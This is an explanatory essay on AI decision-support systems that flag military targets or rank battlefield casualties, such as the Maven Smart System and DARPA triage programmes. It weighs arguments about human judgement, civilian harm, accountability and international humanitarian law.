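# Military AI that flags threats but does not fire: judgement, harm, responsibility and law

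## What flagging systems do and how people act on them

Armed forces gather more video, imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts can look at, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to search this material for threats. A flagging system is AI that detects, sorts, ranks or marks people, objects or places for human attention and cannot itself release a weapon. It is one kind of decision-support system, software that gives people analysis, predictions or recommendations. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, lists decisions about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long among the possible uses of such software. The follow-on action, which is whatever people do because of a flag, therefore need not be a strike. Soldiers may search a house,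 hold a man at a checkpoint, keep a camera on a rooftop, send a medic, or do nothing.

An invented case shows the usual order of events. A drone circles over a farming district and sends back video. Software scans the frames, draws a box round a long flatbed truck and labels it a missile launcher, with a score of 85 percent. An analyst in a command post rewinds the video twenty minutes, sees the truck leave a shed that an earlier report had linked to a rocket unit, and confirms the label. The truck now appears on the command post's shared map, and the software lists three ways to hit it, with a jet nine minutes away at the top. The commander asks a military lawyer about a house sixty metres from the road, waits until the truck is well past it, and approves the strike. The pilot drops the bomb. A second drone films the wreck, software compares the new images with earlier ones, and the analyst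 records a launcher as destroyed.

The truck may have been carrying irrigation pipe, which can look much like a launch tube from above. If so, the software made the first mistake, but the driver died because an analyst, a commander and a pilot each acted on it, and because of an earlier report about a shed.

### The targeting cycle

That strike was the last part of a longer process. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as "an entity or object considered for possible engagement or other actions". A building can therefore be a target long before anyone decides to bomb it, and the eventual action may be to jam its radio instead. The doctrine also separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late for the plan.

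The US joint targeting cycle has six phases, which run from setting aims, through finding, checking and approving targets, to attack and assessment. The phases overlap and loop back.

In the first phase, a commander sets objectives and gives guidance on which kinds of target matter most, what evidence an identification needs, and who may approve what. AI does little here. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge its use for high-level aims to be more aspiration than reality, though computer wargames may shape those aims indirectly. The phase still matters for flagging because the commander's guidance determines what is worth looking for.

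Flagging systems are used mostly in the second phase, target development. Analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and open an electronic folder on each candidate target. Detection software finds candidates in imagery. Fusion software joins the imagery to radar tracks, intercepts and documents about the same object, and ranking software orders the results. The candidates may be people. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that flags a person when data on their daily habits correlate with data on existing suspects.

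Human checks follow, but not every target goes through all of them. In vetting, intelligence agencies review whether a target matches the description in its folder. Under US doctrine, vetting has been optional and meant for targets with a high risk of misidentification or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. All candidates go through validation, in which a board or similar body checks each one against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff also keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

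The third phase matches weapons to targets and estimates the effects, including harm to civilians nearby. Computer models of blast and damage are old, but tools that make recommendations are newer. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American startup that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target. They also mention commentators who hope AI will improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. Trained staff produce these estimates, and under US doctrine no casualty figure is enough by itself to decide whether to strike.

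In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or changes the prioritised list, and staff assign forces to the targets on it. Software can now propose which unit to assign to each target. In phase five, the mission, crews and controllers confirm the target's identity again and check whether it still matters, while software tracks its location. The last phase, assessment, now uses AI too. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the US military's main targeting platform can review damage reports and produce target lists for the next cycle within minutes.

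Fleeting targets go through a shorter sequence, which US forces call "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The truck went through it as follows.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect the truck in the video and mark it | Decide whether the mark deserves a closer look |
| Fix | Combine sensors to establish position and likely identity | Confirm the identification |
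| Track | Follow the truck as it moves | Keep sensors on it and estimate how long the chance will last |
| Target | Rank the available weapons, estimate harm nearby | Check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, then approve or refuse |
| Engage | Pass the coordinates to the unit | Order the attack and release the weapon |
| Assess | Compare pictures from before and after | Judge the result and decide whether to strike again |

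The legal tests do not change when time is short, but the target folder often contains less information, and US doctrine accepts this. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing a target can happen almost at the same time, with a much shorter approval process.

### What the Maven Smart System takes in and puts out

The best-documented platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It distinguishes two things that the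 name "Maven" tends to blur: the computer-vision models that detect objects, and the Smart System, the platform that combines those detections with other information and displays the result.

In 2024 the version of Project Maven's system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. They included drone video, satellite and ground radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Analysts need such systems because they cannot review all the available data themselves. An executive of one commercial satellite firm told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that staff once spent 97 percent of their time just assembling data.

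The system first marks a possible target with a yellow box in a live feed. In the same interface, a user can select the box, see which aircraft or launchers are in reach, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the effect. Klare describes how users can also ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Palantir's *Target Workbench* brochure shows targets as cards on a board like those office teams use to track tasks. Authorised users move each card through the approval process, from identification towards execution. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude filled that role until a 2026 dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on its use. The Pentagon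 then recruited OpenAI and others.

The Maven platform has spread fast. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The US air and missile campaign against Iran began between those dates, on February 28. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, with Maven's help. It is harder to tell how much Maven helped, because Harper's report doesn't give the number of targets that began as machine detections or the number of detections that people rejected.

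At least one study compares the productivity of targeting cells. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examined the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the passage that CSIS quotes, about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The study states that the system is meant to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, a goal that Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also quotes. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. That may be right, but the comparison it relies on concerns efficiency and includes no error rate for either cell.

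### Who acts last

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A flagging system may contain very advanced AI without being an autonomous weapon. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a panel discussion in which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska drew the line at whether the algorithm can link the processing of data to the use of force. A flagging system has no such link, so a person has to turn its output into action. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher attacks it unless something stops the attack, but if a flagging system makes the same error, Blanchard and Bruun note, harm follows only when someone both believes the output and acts on it.

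Whether a system only flags threats or also fires can depend on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode the system detects and selects targets, and an operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode the same equipment fires by itself. Maven, a flagging system, is becoming more closely connected to weapons. According to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket artillery unit in the exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-1 received its targeting data through Maven while loading and deploying its launcher by transport plane. After talks with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the software can run so that an operator approves a target and the system then completes the connection from sensor to weapon. A human has still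 chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, but the description "cannot itself release a weapon" no longer fits the software well. It seems better to classify the arrangement than the product, because the same code can be a flagging system in one headquarters and part of a weapon in another. The classification also has legal consequences, because states disagree about how far Article 36 review, the legal check on new weapons, extends to software that does not fire.

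Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales who sat on the same panel, pointed out that when software detects objects in satellite images, the result passes through several people who can catch a mistake, but far fewer people check it when the software proposes an action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, object to the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it. One mechanism they and others worry about is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

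### How a flag can be wrong

A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a threat, and a miss is a threat that the system fails to flag. A person or an organisation chooses the alert threshold, which is the score at which the software raises a flag. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better system or better data.

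The base rate is the share of everything scanned that really is a threat, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a week and 100 of them are military, a base rate of 1 percent. The software flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is 495. Analysts have 585 flags, of which 90 are right, so precision is about 15 percent. A vendor could still truthfully say that the software catches 90 percent of military vehicles and correctly passes over 95 percent of civilian ones.

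Raising the threshold so that the software flags 70 of the military vehicles and only 1 percent of the civilian ones increases precision to about 41 percent, but it also triples the misses, from 10 to 30. At the original threshold, the same software would have a precision of about 95 percent if the drones were moved to a front-line road where half the traffic is military. An accuracy figure from one place is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another.

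When a system flags a truck as a missile launcher with a score of "85 percent", the score is easy to misread. As the ICRC explains, a machine-learning system identifies a missile by how closely the object matches things labelled as missiles in its training data. The score is not the probability that this truck is a launcher. It could be adjusted to approximate that probability, but only if someone had checked scores against outcomes in similar conditions, and an adversary who disguises launchers as farm trucks would make that check unreliable.

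### The basic rules of attack

Klonowska asked the panel whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. They are legally different, because collateral damage is harm to civilians near a lawful target, whereas a strike based on a false positive targets the civilian. Three duties in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, together cover both kinds of harm.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Software can help establish the facts, but Neil Davison of the ICRC told the panel that its output is only a "technical proxy" for the legal judgement. Detecting a rifle does not establish that the person carrying it may be attacked, because that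 person could be a police officer or a soldier trying to surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In the example, the question about the house was a question of proportionality. The law has no formula for weighing launchers against households, and even a precise damage estimate covers only the expected harm, so the commander must still judge the military advantage and compare the two.

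The duty to take precautions in attack requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit harm to civilians. The commander who let the truck pass the house was taking a precaution. The ICRC reads the law as requiring commanders to assess information from all available sources, and considers that relying solely on one system's output to judge whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to be enough. The duty can also favour using the software. If a commander has a tool that would show a family in the house, it is hard to argue that checking it is not feasible. It is less clear how much time the duty requires, and Davison has asked whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit.

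All three duties bind people. According to the ICRC, humans must make the legal determinations and answer for them, whatever the software shows. That leaves open how far the software's output shapes those determinations, and opinion divides roughly three ways. One view is that people still make the decision, because a flag does not oblige them to act, and that they can use what the software shows them to spare civilians. Critics reply that flagging is already part of the use of force, because software that selects what a commander looks at also helps select whom the commander attacks. A third group focuses on the commanders and institutions that set the thresholds, the approval rules and the number of civilian deaths they will accept. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, systems Israel has used in Gaza.

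## The view that flagging systems leave the decision with people and can spare civilians

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, stated this view briefly on X on March 11, 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran. He wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision software by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), opens with that post. People who hold the view usually also think that software lets staff check targets against more information and leaves better records, and that a force which refuses it will kill people it could have spared. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

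### A person approves the strike

The Israeli military has described its own practice in similar terms. It says it uses AI systems only in the intelligence-gathering phase, early in the targeting process, and that people then corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. The first press reports from Gaza described a much quicker routine, in which officers had only seconds to consider each name the Lavender system produced. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong.

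The moral argument for relying on human approval starts from an old rule of command, which Filler states as "responsibility follows authority" in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii. A captain who is asleep when the ship collides through negligence still loses command. Filler treats a machine's recommendation like any other report that reaches a headquarters. Commanders have always acted on reports from scouts and informants, and a commander who orders artillery fire on an unverified report is at fault for not checking it. On this argument, it does not matter that an algorithm cannot form intentions, because rifles and cruise missiles cannot either, and the intention behind an attack has always belonged to the person who authorised it.

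Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, conclude that the law allows commanders to base attack decisions on software output if their reliance on it is reasonable. The certainty they need depends on the situation, so a headquarters that chooses when and where to attack must verify a target more thoroughly than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. Commanders may rely on the people who developed, tested and reviewed the software instead of testing it themselves. If they rely on those people properly and also consider any other information reasonably available, an attack that unexpectedly kills civilians can still be lawful.

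The same article contains an objection to Cooper's post. Sari and Evans analyse a fictional case, written for British defence staff, in which a commander orders an urgent strike on the advice of a system whose data or analysis on civilian movements is wrong. If the commander can't tell whether the system's advice meets the legal standard, staff may have to collect and reassess the intelligence by hand. That would "slow the targeting cycle down to human speed again" and make the system's purpose unclear. If the commander goes ahead without that reassurance, the decision is "no better than flipping a coin". To decide properly in seconds, a commander would need a system so well tested for the task that little remained to check.

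Defenders can answer that most of the time saved was never spent on judgement. Staff at US headquarters once spent nearly all their hours assembling data, and software can take over that work without shortening the time someone spends studying the result. This is plausible, although Cooper's post does not show which hours were saved. Defenders can also propose giving the software less to do. Sari and Evans suggest that a commander could use it only to estimate how many civilians an attack would probably affect, and then personally weigh that harm against the military advantage. The commander would still have to know that the estimate was reliable.

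Filler wants control to come early, through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do, because a last-second override is often impractical. But Filler concedes that a rule requiring human approval is meaningless once approval has become a procedure. AI can then work as what Filler calls a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. Human approval is therefore a much firmer basis for identifying who is responsible than for concluding that anyone exercised judgement.

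### More data and better checks

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues from the Netherlands Defence Academy and Tilburg University argue for using AI on the grounds that people handle large volumes of data badly and that time pressure makes their biases worse. Groupthink can take hold when intelligence staff assess a situation together. Helicopter crews who receive an initial list of good battle positions may stay anchored to it and overlook better ones. Meerveld and colleagues expect software to reduce these errors because it can process far more material than a planning staff can, and intelligence drawn from more information and perspectives tends to be less biased.

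The invented drone survey from the previous section illustrates how large the benefit could be. Software had flagged 585 vehicles, of which only 90 were military. Suppose that staff compare every flag with radar data, and that the radar data support the flag for 80 percent of the military vehicles and 10 percent of the civilian ones. The list shrinks to 72 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones. Precision rises from 15 percent to 59 percent, and about 445 civilian vehicles come off the list of possible targets, but staff also miss another 18 military vehicles.

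All of this depends on the radar and the camera making different mistakes. If a load of long metal pipes misleads both, the radar might support 80 percent of the false flags too. The list would then contain 72 military vehicles and 396 civilian ones. Precision would still be about 15 percent, but two sensors would now support every flag. An officer who saw only that the sensors agreed would be more confident without good reason. Extra data improves verification to the extent that it is independent, and a fused display may not make that independence easy to judge.

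Meerveld and colleagues accept that AI cannot be free of bias. Every machine-learning system needs assumptions to generalise beyond its training data, and that data often records past human decisions, including bad ones. They see this as an opportunity, because finding such a bias may teach a force about its own past performance. Someone has to look for the bias, though, preferably before the system is in use.

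Additional data could help spare civilians by allowing a system to detect whether they are present. Sari and Evans think this should be relatively straightforward, at least compared with nominating people for attack. Everyone who is not a member of the enemy's armed forces is a civilian, and civilians do not easily lose that status. A lawful human target, by contrast, can become protected within seconds by surrendering, and the system would have to recognise that. The software may therefore be better suited to providing reasons to hold fire than reasons to open fire, although it would still have trouble detecting people under a roof.

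### What the 18th Airborne Corps comparison measured

Supporters of Maven often cite the 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people did the work of 2,000. The corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and that test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But by 2022 the platform was central to the corps' targeting.

The comparison measured speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. That is also the ratio of 2,000 people to 20, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the result as a reduction in personnel. Probasco wrote the original study. Either result is an impressive gain in efficiency, but neither account includes a count of civilians harmed. The exercise could not have produced one, because nobody lived near its targets, whereas the 2003 cell was working in a real war.

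Needing fewer staff to process targets could still help civilians indirectly. A headquarters that needs 20 people for this work could assign another 50 to challenge the identifications and still be far below the old total. It could also use the spare staff to attack more targets. Sari and Evans write that US forces did this with Maven in Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that tools that do not exist yet will bring similar savings elsewhere, for instance in the 72 hours that US forces take to plan a day's air sorties, and they expect quality and human judgement to be maintained.

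### What the software records

Investigators who ask why a commander approved a strike often depend on what tired people remember of a few stressful minutes. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, since fear, time pressure and faulty memory shape them. AI-enabled systems can record what information was considered and which options were rejected, and on this view that evidence makes it easier to hold people to account. If the truck from the opening example turned out to be carrying irrigation pipe, a log could show the frame that the software had labelled, its score, the age of the report about the shed and the name of the analyst who confirmed the label.

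Comparing the software's logs with human memory somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because targeting staffs kept folders, chat logs and strike video long before they had machine learning. A log also cannot always explain the output it preserves. Sari and Evans note that even the engineers who built a system may be unable to say how it reached a particular result. An investigator would learn that the truck scored 85 percent, but perhaps not that the score came from the shape of its load. The log would also show that the analyst clicked "confirm" after, say, eleven seconds, but not what the analyst looked at or thought about in that time.

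Filler anticipates part of this under the heading "Traceability is not Accountability", which distinguishes the technical ability to reconstruct how an output came about from a person's duty to answer for what happened. Filler proposes making logs tamper-resistant, attaching names to design trade-offs and accepted risks as well as to the final approval, and deploying a system only when someone can show clear lines of human responsibility for it. The argument is good under those conditions, and it would be stronger if someone outside the force that carried out the strike could read the log.

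### Whether refusing the software is irresponsible

Meerveld and colleagues conclude that it would be "irresponsible and unethical" to ignore AI's ability to relieve human limitations, because doing so may increase the risks to soldiers and civilians. Filler reaches a similar position through the philosophical idea of dirty hands, which concerns leaders who cannot avoid doing wrong. Filler argues that a commander who keeps to a slower and less discriminating human process when a more precise AI-enabled one is available accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety". Those deaths are as real as the ones caused by a machine's error, though the victims are harder to identify.

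The argument is strong against anyone who assumes that human targeting is the safe default. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Kahn and colleagues add the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but each one needs a further argument that software would have prevented it. In Belgrade, the target databases did not show the embassy at its actual location, so a program that relied on them would have had no basis for flagging the error.

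Whether a flagging tool can spare civilians depends on whether it is more accurate in the place where the force will use it. Meerveld and colleagues do not show this for targeting. Their examples include terrain analysis, wargames, route planning for ships and a program for picking sports teams, and they do not compare civilian harm with and without AI. Filler faults the commander who passes over options that are more precise but "less proven", but it is hard to see how a commander could know that an unproven system was more precise. Elsewhere in the chapter, Filler writes that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody can understand.

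These objections leave only a conditional duty to use flagging tools. If a force has tested a tool under realistic conditions and found that it makes fewer serious errors than its staff do, the force needs a justification for leaving it unused. Until then, the same reasoning supports a duty to run the test, which does less harm than adopting a worse tool or leaving a better one unused. The record of civilian deaths in actual wars could also provide the missing evidence, if it were clear enough.

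The political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects this framing, and told Computer Weekly that war is a "socio-political problem" which more technology makes worse. Meerveld and colleagues could accept much of this and still reply that once a war has started, someone will choose targets whether or not the information is good. Schwarz's point is a stronger objection to governments that expect better targeting to make a war acceptable than to an officer trying to find out who is in a house.

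### Sorting the wounded

The benefits are easiest to see in casualty triage, the sorting of wounded people by how urgently they need treatment when there are too many to treat at once. Medics typically separate those who need care immediately from those who can wait, those with minor wounds and those who will probably die even with treatment. Software that ranks the wounded is a flagging system that leads to medical action, and the wounded, unlike missile crews, generally want to be detected. A false alarm takes some of a medic's time, which may matter a great deal to another patient, but the medic discovers the error on arrival and can move on.

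DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition for such technology. Its programme manager, the retired Army doctor Jeremy Pamplin, calls present triage methods "time consuming and fragile" in DARPA's account of an earlier round. In the competition, drones and robots search for casualties, and software uses their sensor data to look for life-threatening injuries such as heavy bleeding or a blocked airway. The final in November 2026 simulated a tornado hitting an open-air market. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that there were 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, others slumped in cars or wandering and asking for help. A University of Maryland team won the $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots.

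Kimberly Elenberg, of a rival team at Carnegie Mellon University, says in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*, "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty incidents". In its programme summary, DARPA (2026) equates time saved with lives saved. That is reasonable to expect for a patient who is bleeding to death, if the time saved is used to treat that patient.

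Medics may not catch the software's mistake if it ranks someone too low. University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* quotes a member of the winning team as saying that robots overlook people who are half-buried in rubble, hidden by foliage or missing a limb if the training data contained nothing similar. These unusual cases can also be urgent, since a person who has just lost a leg may have only minutes to live. According to DARPA's summary, medics now examine all casualties by hand in the first round of triage, but with the new technology they would examine only the priority casualties. They would soon see a patient wrongly ranked near the top and could correct the mistake, but someone with internal bleeding who was wrongly ranked near the bottom might go unexamined.

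Supporters can reply that with three medics and 54 casualties, some people will have to wait to be examined under any method. The system can also repeat the ranking every few minutes, so that a patient whose pulse is falling moves up the list. A trial could compare preventable deaths when medics use the system and when they work alone. This makes triage easier to assess than targeting, where the people who could report an error are often dead.

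### In the Moment

A second DARPA programme deals with a harder part of triage, the choices on which experienced medics disagree. Turek (2024) says in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme aims to develop algorithms aligned with the decision-making attributes of trusted humans. The researchers measured four attributes. "Merit focus" is how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how far they favour patients close to their own military unit. The other two concern the medic's own safety and the choice between treating the current patient and searching for others.

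*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, published by Kitware, which helped build the software, describes how the software chooses between options. A medic's answers to test dilemmas are used to set a target score for each attribute. A large language model then rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose a drunk driver and a passenger have similar injuries, and a medic has a merit-focus score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates "treat the passenger first" at 0.8 and "treat the driver first" at 0.1, the software chooses the driver, because 0.1 is closer to 0.3. The model also writes an explanation for its ratings.

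*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants answered triage dilemmas, saw decisions by software that matched their own profile more or less closely, and rated how far they trusted each decision-maker. They trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The result for delegation was much stronger. When participants had to delegate to either aligned software or an unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned software 85 percent of the time, which was the programme's goal for its second phase.

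These results measure whether medics would hand over a decision, and they contain no survival figures. They don't measure whether the software decided correctly either, because the programme chose dilemmas with several defensible answers. Agreement with the medic is also a questionable standard for some of the attributes. Sari and Evans note that the law requires soldiers to respect and protect wounded enemies who have stopped fighting, and the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who receives treatment first. A medic with a strong affiliation focus might well put their own unit first and trust software that did the same, but both choices would break the rule. An advantage of the software is that a medical command can inspect its numerical preferences and set them to zero, which it cannot do with a medic's preferences.

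Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, enables "human-off-the-loop delegation", meaning that the software would decide without a person approving each choice. That may be the right design for a field hospital with no doctor available. But its supporters could no longer defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision. They would have to show that more of the wounded survive when it is used.

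## The view that flagging is already part of the use of force

Cooper's assurance was about who makes the final decision. A group of mostly European researchers is more concerned with the earlier stage, when software selects which few of ten thousand vehicles a commander will hear about. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute that such software merely augments human decisions. Drawing on reports of how Israel has used it since October 2023, they argue that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

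These critics accept that a person approves the strike. Taylor Woodcock's doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), grants that people may keep the capacity to decide, but argues that the software enables some choices and constrains others. Ingvild Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes a spectrum of ways to distribute agency between people and machines, some of which leave people much more agency than others. The ICRC's narrower position concerns how people use the software, not whether a flag is itself a use of force. The ICRC wants people to make the legal determinations and doubts that one system's output is enough to verify a target.

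Several of these researchers are close colleagues. Woodcock and Klonowska shared an office while they wrote their theses, and Dorsey has published with both Bo and Woodcock. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than one might assume from the number of publications.

### Producing hostilities together

Writing in a personal capacity on the ICRC's blog, Klonowska (2022) argued that decision aids contribute, along with operators, soldiers and commanders, to a "co-production of hostilities", because the result would have been different without the software.

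The strike on the flatbed truck fits this description. Without the detection software, the analyst would have had no reason to rewind that stretch of video, and the truck would have driven on. Without the old report about the shed, the analyst might have dismissed the label. Without the commander's approval, the pilot would not have dropped the bomb. Each contribution was necessary but none was sufficient, so an inquiry that examined only the approval, or only the software's error, would miss much of what led to the driver's death.

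Taken literally, the test is too broad because it would also cover jet fuel, without which the attack could not have happened. Klonowska narrows it to technologies that interpret, translate or filter information before someone acts on it, and that a force intends to use for critical decisions in the conduct of hostilities. The narrower test covers software that recognises targets in video, but not a camera that only relays the video.

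The law already treats some human flagging as fighting. On the ICRC's reading, a civilian who marks targets for attacking forces takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection from attack while doing so. It would be odd to treat the same work as office support when software does it. But this rule determines whom soldiers may attack, and it does not make the spotter the person who ordered the fire. Joint production is a good argument that flagging is part of the attack, but it is much less useful for judging how much of the decision the software has taken over.

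That part can also grow after a force has bought the software. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out that operators came to use Maven's original video-analysis tool for targeting by experimenting with it. They call this "intention creep".

### How software shapes a choice before anyone makes it

A flagging system leaves most things out, and this is one of its best-supported effects. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (Klonowska, 2026) draws on field observations and 16 interviews with officers, engineers and lawyers, mostly American and Dutch. One case is Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that works with unmanned and AI systems. Its dashboards were supposed to provide a "single pane of glass", one screen that combines many streams of data. Klonowska concludes that such dashboards influence in advance what merits attention and what people act on. She did not establish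 which attacks would have gone differently without them. That would be hard to do, because there is usually a record when an analyst rejects a flag, but if the software never marks a family in a courtyard, there is no flag to reject.

Dorsey's article *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) compares the commander's position to "looking at the world through a straw". The screen may show three recommended courses of action but not how many others exist or how the system ranked them.

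The label matters as well as the selection, because an analyst who sees a box labelled "missile launcher" on a video asks whether the label is right instead of asking what is on the road. Woodcock predicts a slower effect on the law's own categories. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she says that "civilian" and "soldier" can take on new meanings when software continually sorts people into those categories. If a system marks thousands of men as fighters partly because of their age and movements, staff may come to treat age and movement as what makes someone a fighter. The interview's introduction gives the example, without figures, that software is more likely to identify a middle-aged man on a road as a target than a woman on the same road.

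Confidence scores cause a different problem, because lawyers and engineers use the word "confidence" differently. As Klonowska told the Asser Institute in *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025), a lawyer may mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, while an engineer means a statistical estimate that an object is, for example, a tank. Her thesis reports that users often find the scores frustrating. Militaries have experimented with setting thresholds in advance so that users reject the system less often. Suppose a headquarters displays everything that scores above 0.7 and hides the numbers. Two trucks that scored 0.71 and 0.99 now appear in identical boxes, and the analyst can't see that the first identification was much weaker.

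Displaying the numbers would not settle the legal question either. Humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but a score of 0.85 does not mean the commander is left with 15 percent doubt, because the commander may also know that the enemy disguises its launchers or that a wedding is taking place that day. Klonowska therefore warns against translating scores into legal doubt. The frustration and the preset thresholds have been observed in practice, but nobody knows how many attacks they have affected.

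It may also be unclear why the software raised a flag. Woodcock gives the example of a program that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, but turned out to be looking for snow in the background. In the best-known version of this experiment, researchers deliberately chose training photographs that would produce the flaw, to see whether people would notice it, so the experiment shows that such flaws can occur but not how often they do. A launcher detector could make the same kind of mistake if most of the launchers in its training images stood beside earth walls. Technical access may not reveal the problem. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) accepts that users who can read a system's source code may still be unable to predict its outputs.

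Woodcock concludes from this that the law could excuse more mistakes the less anyone understands the software. An attack on the wrong target may be lawful if the mistake was reasonable, and errors may start to count as reasonable if commanders cannot foresee them because the system is opaque. That does not have to follow, because a commander who cannot foresee a system's specific errors may still know that it is unpredictable. Klonowska proposes a standard of "reasonable reliance", under which commanders must actively question whether to trust the system in the situation they face.

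Finally, the software can produce candidate targets faster than staff can check them. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, written after the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that speed and volume push people to approve outputs when they should be questioning the underlying intelligence. They defend the delays and handovers that software is meant to remove, which engineers call friction, because staff use that time to verify, doubt and assess the law.

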